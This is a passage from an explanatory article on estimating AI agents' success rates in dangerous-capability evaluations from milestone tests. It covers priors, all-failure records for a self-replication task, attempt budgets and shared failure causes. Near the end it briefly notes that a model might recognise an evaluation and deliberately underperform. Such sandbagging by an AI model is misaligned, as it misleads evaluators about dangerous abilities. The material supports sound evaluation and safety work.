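| 99.9% | 0% |

In the last row, the interval always misses the true rate because even ten successes in ten tests give an upper limit of 99.77%. Long tasks contain many steps that an agent almost never fails, so the average over all possible rates is a poor guide to them. The researchers also varied the distribution of true rates while keeping the uniform prior. Coverage was generally at least as good as with the usual error bars, particularly in small samples.

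They tested a hierarchical model on questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text. The overall success rate θ has a uniform prior, and each text has its own rate drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where d controls how similar the texts' rates are and also has a prior. This was the only method compared that had the right coverage at every sample size. But the simulated data came from the same hierarchical model, so the test shows how the method performs when its assumptions are true.

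An evaluator could check coverage on a real agent by testing a few steps a thousand times each, drawing random batches of ten from each step's results, and counting how many of the batches' intervals contain that step's long-run rate. This would be practical for short milestones that a program can grade.

### Steps that differ in kind

A shared prior assumes that the steps are exchangeable, meaning that before testing, the evaluator has no reason to expect one step to be harder than another. This is often false within a single task. For example, the evaluator can tell in advance that listing the files in a folder is easier than writing a working exploit.

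The evaluator can group the steps by type and fit a prior to each group. In the ten-step example, the five highest counts might belong to simple commands and the five lowest to writing code. The group means would then be 96% and 64%. The estimate for a coding step with 8 successes out of 10 would move towards 64% instead of the overall mean of 80%.

However, smaller groups make the fit less reliable. In both groups, the counts vary no more than expected from sampling noise, so the variance method sets τ² to zero and gives every step its group's mean. But five steps per group are too few to justify treating the steps as identical. A hierarchical model is better here because it allows for the possibility that they differ. The evaluator also has to choose the groups before seeing the counts, because grouping steps by their results would make each group look uniform even if its steps differed.

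### One hard step among easy ones

The pull towards the group causes the largest error when one step is far harder than the rest, because that step largely determines the task's success rate. If its true success rate is 1%, it will probably fail all ten tests. The Beta(4, 1) prior then gives it a posterior mean of 4/15, or 27%, so the estimate for the whole task could be about 27 times the true value. With a uniform prior, the step's posterior mean would be 8%.

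Hasan and colleagues tested the extreme form of pooling on their 57 mathematics problems by replacing each problem's own record of completing a known strategy with the average record across all problems. The prediction error rose for every model, from 3.7 to 21.2 successes for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.0 to 5.7 for GPT-5.5. On 25 problems, Opus had a higher success rate without a sketch than the average rate with one, so no estimate of its ability to find a strategy could fit those results. The fitted priors in their main method pool only partially and keep each problem's own counts, which is probably why they did much better.

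More tests at the weakest step reduce the problem. If the step passes 10 of 1,000 tests, the same Beta(4, 1) prior gives an estimate of 1.4%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework tested on mathematics benchmarks, recommends adding samples until the credible intervals narrow to a width chosen in advance. When step success rates are multiplied together, the evaluator should set this width as a proportion of each rate, because mistaking 1% for 5% multiplies the final estimate by five, while mistaking 91% for 95% hardly changes it.

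### Counts from an older model

Evaluators often have an earlier model's results on the same steps. Adding those counts to the prior reduces the number of new tests needed, but it can make the estimate too high if the newer model is worse at a step. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Gemini 3.7 Flash was worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at finishing the security task after finding the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 205 of 210 times from that point, and adding this record to a uniform prior gives Beta(206, 6). If Gemini 3.7 Flash then passed 4 of 10 tests, the estimate would still be 95%.

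Fine-tuning can also affect tasks unevenly. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on 104 banking support tasks. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of these drops may be noise, since the change was individually significant on only 46 tasks, counting both rises and falls.

One solution is to discount the old counts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, use this method to choose training tasks for a model whose abilities change as it learns. Leaving out their adjustment for untested tasks, the rule is

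new α = (1 − λ) × old α + λ × α₀ + new successes

with the same rule for β and failures. Here Beta(α₀, β₀) is the original prior, and λ sets how much of the past to forget. With λ = 0 the evaluator keeps every old count, and with λ = 1 none of them.

Suppose an old model passed a step in 9 of 10 tests and a new model passes it in 3 of 10. Starting from a uniform prior, keeping all the old counts gives an estimate of 59%, ignoring them gives 33%, and halving them (λ = 0.5) gives 50%. If the evaluator repeats this with ten tests for each new model, the total α + β approaches 2 + 10/λ. With λ = 0.5, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 22 tests.

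Shen and colleagues note that a larger λ makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier. Discounting by a fixed amount does not fully solve the problem. For the Gemini models, even λ = 0.95 leaves an estimate of 68% after 4 passes in 10. The evaluator should first check whether the old prior could plausibly have produced the new counts. Under Beta(206, 6), the probability of 4 or fewer passes in 10 is less than one in a million, which is reason enough to drop the old results.

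For steps without new tests, *BOTS* can also estimate success rates from two reference models, one weak and one strong. If the new model's average success rate on the tested tasks is halfway between theirs, the method assumes its rate on an untested task is also halfway between theirs. This would not have worked for the Gemini models, because the newer one had improved at finding the value but become worse at what followed.

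Results from the same model on other tasks may be a safer source. Hasan and colleagues fitted their priors to 38 of the problems and made predictions for the other 19. The average error differed by less than 0.25 successes out of 114 from the average error with priors fitted to all 57. However, the predictions also used the test problems' own results, and the problems were all of the same general kind.

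The data also has to come from runs under the same conditions as the test. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the same researchers predicted 78.5 successes in trials with four parallel attempts and observed 93. The first part of each attempt succeeded 35% of the time in these trials, compared with 27% in the runs that supplied the data. The prompt included the size of the model's token budget, which may have changed its behaviour, but the researchers did not test this separately.

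Learned priors can also be wrong, so an evaluator should publish a range of estimates that covers both learned and fixed priors. For the ten-step example, the uniform prior gives 4.3%, the fitted prior gives 9.3%, and the fitted mean with α + β = 20 gives 10.4%. Publishing the counts also lets readers apply their own priors. If a safety decision depends on whether the rate is above 5%, the evaluator needs more tests than these ten samples per step.

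## What can be concluded when the agent fails every test at every step?

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues reported two such cases. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on "Implement paper", a four-milestone task from a set that measured whether an agent could spread by itself. Each model made ten unaided runs from a prepared state at each milestone and failed all forty. With uniform priors, the milestone method gave a 97.5% credible bound below 1 in 2,700 for the success rate of one complete run. An evaluator who ran only the whole task, with a uniform prior on its success rate, would need almost 10,000 failures to reach the same bound. The milestone method needs far fewer because it multiplies the success rates of the four milestones.

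### The bound on one complete run

After ten failures, the posterior for a single milestone is Beta(1, 11). *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the usual two-sided 95% interval for this case, from 0.23% to 28.5%. The interval excludes zero, the rate that fits ten failures best, so a one-sided bound makes more sense here.

Multiplying four bounds of 28.5% gives 1 in 152, which is about 18 times the published figure and much too high. If the agent really passed every milestone 28.5% of the time, it would have only about a 1.5 in a million chance of failing all forty tests. One milestone might be that easy, but it's very unlikely that all four are. A 97.5% bound should leave 1 in 40 of the posterior probability above it, but less than 1 in 6,000 lies above 1 in 152.

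*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when analysts reuse them in later calculations. The published bound of 1 in 2,700 has the same problem. Someone who treats it as the success rate will calculate a 31% chance of at least one success in 1,000 complete runs. But the posterior mean success rate is (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 20,736, and averaging over the posterior gives a chance below 5%.

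The same paper points out that default priors can give conflicting advice when there are no successes. With four milestones, the conflict becomes enormous:

| Prior | Posterior mean for one complete run |
|---|---|
| Uniform on the whole task | 1 in 5,600 |
| Uniform on each milestone | 1 in 21,000 |
| Jeffreys on each milestone | 1 in 230,000 |
| α = β = 1/50 on each milestone | 1 in 64 billion |

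Forty failures cannot settle which of these is right, because they only count against success rates high enough that the agent would probably have succeeded at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures such evidence with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Kaur applies it to tests that look for harmful answers, but the calculation is the same here. Forty failures are 8.7 times as probable if the agent passes each milestone 5% of the time as they are if it passes 10% of the time, but only 1.2 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. At those two lower rates, the agent would complete the task once in 1.6 billion runs or once in 100 million, yet it would produce this record almost equally often. The identical records of Gemini Pro and Ultra are therefore weak evidence that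 the two were equally capable.

Kaur recommends making tests more discriminating rather than more numerous. In one example, a dangerous model fails a test 10% of the time and a safe one fails it 90% of the time, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the dangerous model instead misbehaves on 0.1% of a benchmark's prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, the same shift in the odds would require about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer. An evaluator of agents could apply this by giving hints or more favourable starting states, as long as a harmless agent would still usually fail.

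### The same forty failures as a confidence statement

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" record without a prior. They ask which combinations of the four success rates would produce forty failures with a probability of at least 2.5%. That probability is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰

Among the combinations that pass this test, the product of the four rates is highest when they are equal. Each is then 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, and the product is about 1 in 16,600.

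Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to run forty tests, to claim a success rate of at most 1 in 16,600 if all of them fail, and to claim nothing otherwise. If the true rate is higher, there is less than a 2.5% chance that all forty tests fail and the evaluator makes a false claim. The 2.5% limit applies to each task separately, so an evaluator who uses the rule on twenty tasks could have up to a 40% chance of making at least one false claim.

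The credible bound of 1 in 2,700 has no such guarantee. It describes what someone who started with uniform priors should believe after forty failures. For a single milestone the two kinds of bound are almost equal, but here they differ by a factor of six. One reason is that, before any tests, uniform priors on the four milestones put about 95% probability on the agent's chance of completing the task being above 1 in 2,700.

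The researchers decline to compare their results with the published bound because the two differ in kind. Also, Phuong's team made a claim about one complete run, whereas the reanalysis mainly concerns an agent that can keep trying.

### What a failed attempt erases

A record of no successes can be less reassuring than it looks if the agent will get more attempts. After 100 failed complete runs, a uniform prior on the agent's chance of completing the task gives about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 100. Tuyl and colleagues criticise a related misuse of the 3/n rule of thumb, treating three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future series. With the same prior, the chance of four or more successes in the next 100 runs is about 6%.

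For a task with milestones, the risk also depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata's team gives the agent B attempts in total and counts each try at a milestone as one attempt. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, as when a network detects an intruder and revokes all the access the intruder has gained. If the agent keeps its progress, it loses only the failed attempt, as when a stolen password still works after a later command fails.

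With k milestones that each have a small success rate p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is approximately

- B × pᵏ under full reset
- (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps its progress

Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row, and that run can end at almost any of the B attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can be spread over the B attempts in about Bᵏ/k! ways. The second approximation also requires B × p to be small.

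Suppose there are four milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and the agent has 100 attempts. Under full reset, its chance of finishing is about 1 in 10 billion. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1 in 275,000. Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies it by almost 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

The researchers then asked how many attempts the "Implement paper" record covers if the risk of completion must be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Under full reset, a simple formula shows that the record covers 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only ten attempts. The agent needs at least four attempts to finish the task, so ten attempts leave room for six failures.

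There is also a result for complete runs, which end at the first failure or when the agent finishes. The record covers 166 of them. A complete run can use up to four attempts, so this number is not directly comparable with the others.

An agent working on a computer usually keeps its files, notes and passwords after an error, unless someone removes them. So for many computer tasks, the right number of attempts is probably closer to ten than to 169.

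### Counting the ways to finish

The simple formula comes from a counting argument. Under full reset, an agent with B attempts and four milestones has to end with four successes in a row. These can end at attempt 4, attempt 5 and so on up to attempt B, which makes B − 3 possibilities. Each has a probability of at most p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, so

risk ≤ (B − 3) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

After forty failures, the upper limit for the product is about 1 in 16,600. Multiplying this limit by 166 gives just under 1%, and B − 3 equals 166 when B is 169.

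If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall on any four of the B attempts. Tasks with checkpoints lie between these two cases. With a checkpoint halfway through, the agent needs two successes in a row to reach it and two more in a row to finish.

| What a failure erases | Number of ways to finish | Attempts covered by the count |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | B − 3 | 169 |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway through | (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 | 20 |
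| Nothing | B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24 | 9 |

A single checkpoint therefore reduces the number of attempts from 169 to 20. If an evaluator does not know whether the agent could save its work halfway, 20 is the safer number to use.

The count slightly overstates the risk because it ignores the failures that must happen in between. Including them exactly raises the limit from nine attempts to ten for an agent that keeps its progress. Under full reset, an agent that passes the first milestone and fails the second has used two attempts, which leaves fewer chances to start again.

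The exact limit is harder to find under full reset because the risk isn't highest when all four success rates are equal. It is slightly higher when the first milestone is a little harder than the others, probably because failing there wastes only one attempt. Yanambaka Venkata's team therefore divided all the plausible combinations of rates into about 1.3 million small regions. Because the risk rises with every milestone's success rate, they only had to check the corner of each region where all four rates are highest. At 185 attempts the risk was below 1% in every region, but at 186 four equal rates already give a risk slightly above 1%.

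The argument does not require the attempts to be independent. An agent may change its strategy, remember earlier failures or take advice from a user, as long as its chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever happened before.

### More failures, and how to share them

The next table shows how the number of covered attempts changes with the size of the record, again for a risk of at most 1% with 97.5% confidence. The full-reset column uses the simple formula.

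| All-zero record | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures at each of 4 milestones | 15 | 6 |
| 10 failures at each of 4 milestones | 169 | 10 |
| 20 failures at each of 4 milestones | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 failures at each of 4 milestones | 37,061 | 37 |
| 10 failures at each of 3 milestones | 8 | 4 |
| 10 failures at each of 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |

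If the agent keeps its progress, a record with four milestones covers about as many attempts as there were tests at each milestone, so the evaluator would need around a thousand failures per milestone to cover a campaign of a thousand attempts. The gap between this case and full reset is even wider for larger campaigns. For a million attempts at four milestones with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in total under full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

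The last row may overstate what the failures show. Going from four milestones to six adds only twenty failures, but it multiplies the number of attempts covered under full reset by about 1,300. This is justified if all six milestones are real obstacles that the agent must overcome separately. But if an evaluator has split one obstacle into three parts, and an agent that overcomes the first will easily manage the other two, the extra failures provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

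When all the milestones are hard, the evaluator should divide the tests equally among them. If the evaluator ran 25 tests at one milestone and five at each of the others, forty failures would give a weaker upper limit on the chance of one complete run, 1 in 5,800 instead of the 1 in 16,600 from an equal split. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) similarly reports that dividing tests evenly among a system's components is best when the system's structure is symmetrical.

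Checkpoints can change the best way to divide tests among milestones. Suppose the agent must pass three milestones in a row to reach a checkpoint, then one more to finish. If its success rate at each milestone is 1% and it has 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 1% chance of ever reaching the checkpoint. Once there, it will almost certainly finish, because it can keep retrying the last milestone. Tests of the last milestone would hardly affect the estimated risk, so nearly all the tests should go to the first three.

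Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the risk is small and the number of attempts is large, the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent will rarely complete within its budget. The plan spends a vanishing share on stretches the agent will almost certainly complete, and a reduced share on milestones in between. With about 200 attempts in the example above, the single milestone should get roughly half as many tests as each of the others. The evaluator has to choose the plan before seeing any results, or the guarantee no longer holds.

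Steps that always succeed can also help. If a task begins with a scripted step that the agent must repeat after every failure, each new try uses up an extra attempt. In an example with six steps, three of which always succeed, accounting for this reduces the number of failures required for 100 attempts from 78 to 63.

### States the agent reaches by itself

All these limits depend on the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever states it reaches. The test results cannot show whether this assumption holds.

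An all-zero record makes the assumption harder to defend because there are no successful runs to continue from, so every test after the first milestone has to start from a state that someone else prepared. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself might have useful notes or a better understanding of the task that it would lack if it started from the golden solution.

However, the limit is still valid if the prepared states are easier than the ones the agent would reach. An evaluator who mainly wants to rule out a dangerous ability can prepare easy states, with clean code, clear notes and all the information the agent might need. The limit is easier to defend if the agent still fails. If it succeeds, the evaluator no longer has an all-zero record, but has learned where the agent might become dangerous.

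The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal another way. Højmark and colleagues attribute the low milestone estimates in their experiment to this assumption. Failing every milestone test doesn't show how often an agent might succeed by other routes. If an agent had a 1% chance of finishing by an unforeseen route, its success rate would be more than 160 times the limit of 1 in 16,600, and the milestone tests might never reveal it. Complete runs let the agent take any route, so an evaluator should report their results too, even though they give a much weaker limit.

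### Learning from failure

Each test starts afresh, so the agent cannot learn from the previous one. In deployment, it might read an error message and do better on the next attempt. Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent passes each with probability 1% on the first attempt and 20% on every later one. There is a 67% chance that it would fail all 40 fresh tests. But if it keeps its progress and has 20 attempts in total, it has a 41% chance of finishing the task. If its chance of passing stayed at 1% on every attempt, the probability of finishing would be about 1 in 23,000.

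An evaluator could reduce this problem by letting the agent make several attempts within one test and keep its memory between them. Each test would count as one failure only if the agent failed every attempt. These tests would cost more but would measure whether the agent can improve within that number of attempts.

### One hidden cause behind every milestone

In the earlier example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition determined whether the agent passed both milestones or neither. If the condition holds with probability r for a whole campaign, multiplying the rates from fresh tests gives r², but an agent that keeps its progress finishes in two attempts with probability r.

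The same condition undermines the guarantee for an all-zero record. Suppose r is 5%, there are four milestones, and each of the forty tests draws the hidden condition afresh. All forty tests fail 13% of the time. The evaluator then claims that ten attempts carry a risk of at most 1%, although the agent has a 5% chance of finishing in its first four attempts. The rule therefore leads to a false claim 13% of the time, when it should do so less than 2.5% of the time.

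Engineers who test safety software have long worried about failures with shared causes, because two programs written separately can fail on the same input. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) therefore calculate limits on a whole system's probability of failure from tests of its components, without assuming that the components fail independently. Their examples include the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

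If a system fails only when all its components fail, their limit is

ln(1/α) / N

where N is the total number of component tests, none of which produced a failure, and 1 − α is the confidence level. A task with mandatory milestones has the same structure, with passing a milestone in place of a component failure. For the forty tests of "Implement paper" at 97.5% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%. Forty failed complete runs would give almost the same limit, 8.8%.

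Without an assumption about shared causes, the limit for one complete run therefore rises from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 11 (9.2%). Testing the milestones separately then has no advantage over running the whole task forty times, except that it may take fewer resources. The higher limit describes the worst case, in which one hidden condition decides everything, and real tasks probably lie between the two limits. The forty failures are not enough to tell where, because without any successes we cannot check whether success at one milestone goes together with success at another.

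Failures can also share a cause in the tests themselves. A broken tool, a token limit that is too low or a prompt that the model refuses could make all forty runs fail. Kaur adds that a model might recognise the evaluation and deliberately underperform. If one such decision governs every test, the tests together can provide no more information about the model than that decision does, so running more of them does not help.

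*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to include such doubts. The assessor states how confident they are that the outcomes of successive tests are positively or negatively correlated. Among the priors that fit these beliefs, the method then finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after a series of passed tests. An evaluator of agents could apply the same method to a series of failed tests.

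A simpler check is to have a person or a stronger agent attempt the same tests with the same tools and limits. If they pass, the tests are possible, and a broken tool is much less likely to explain the forty failures. The model under test could still be underperforming deliberately.
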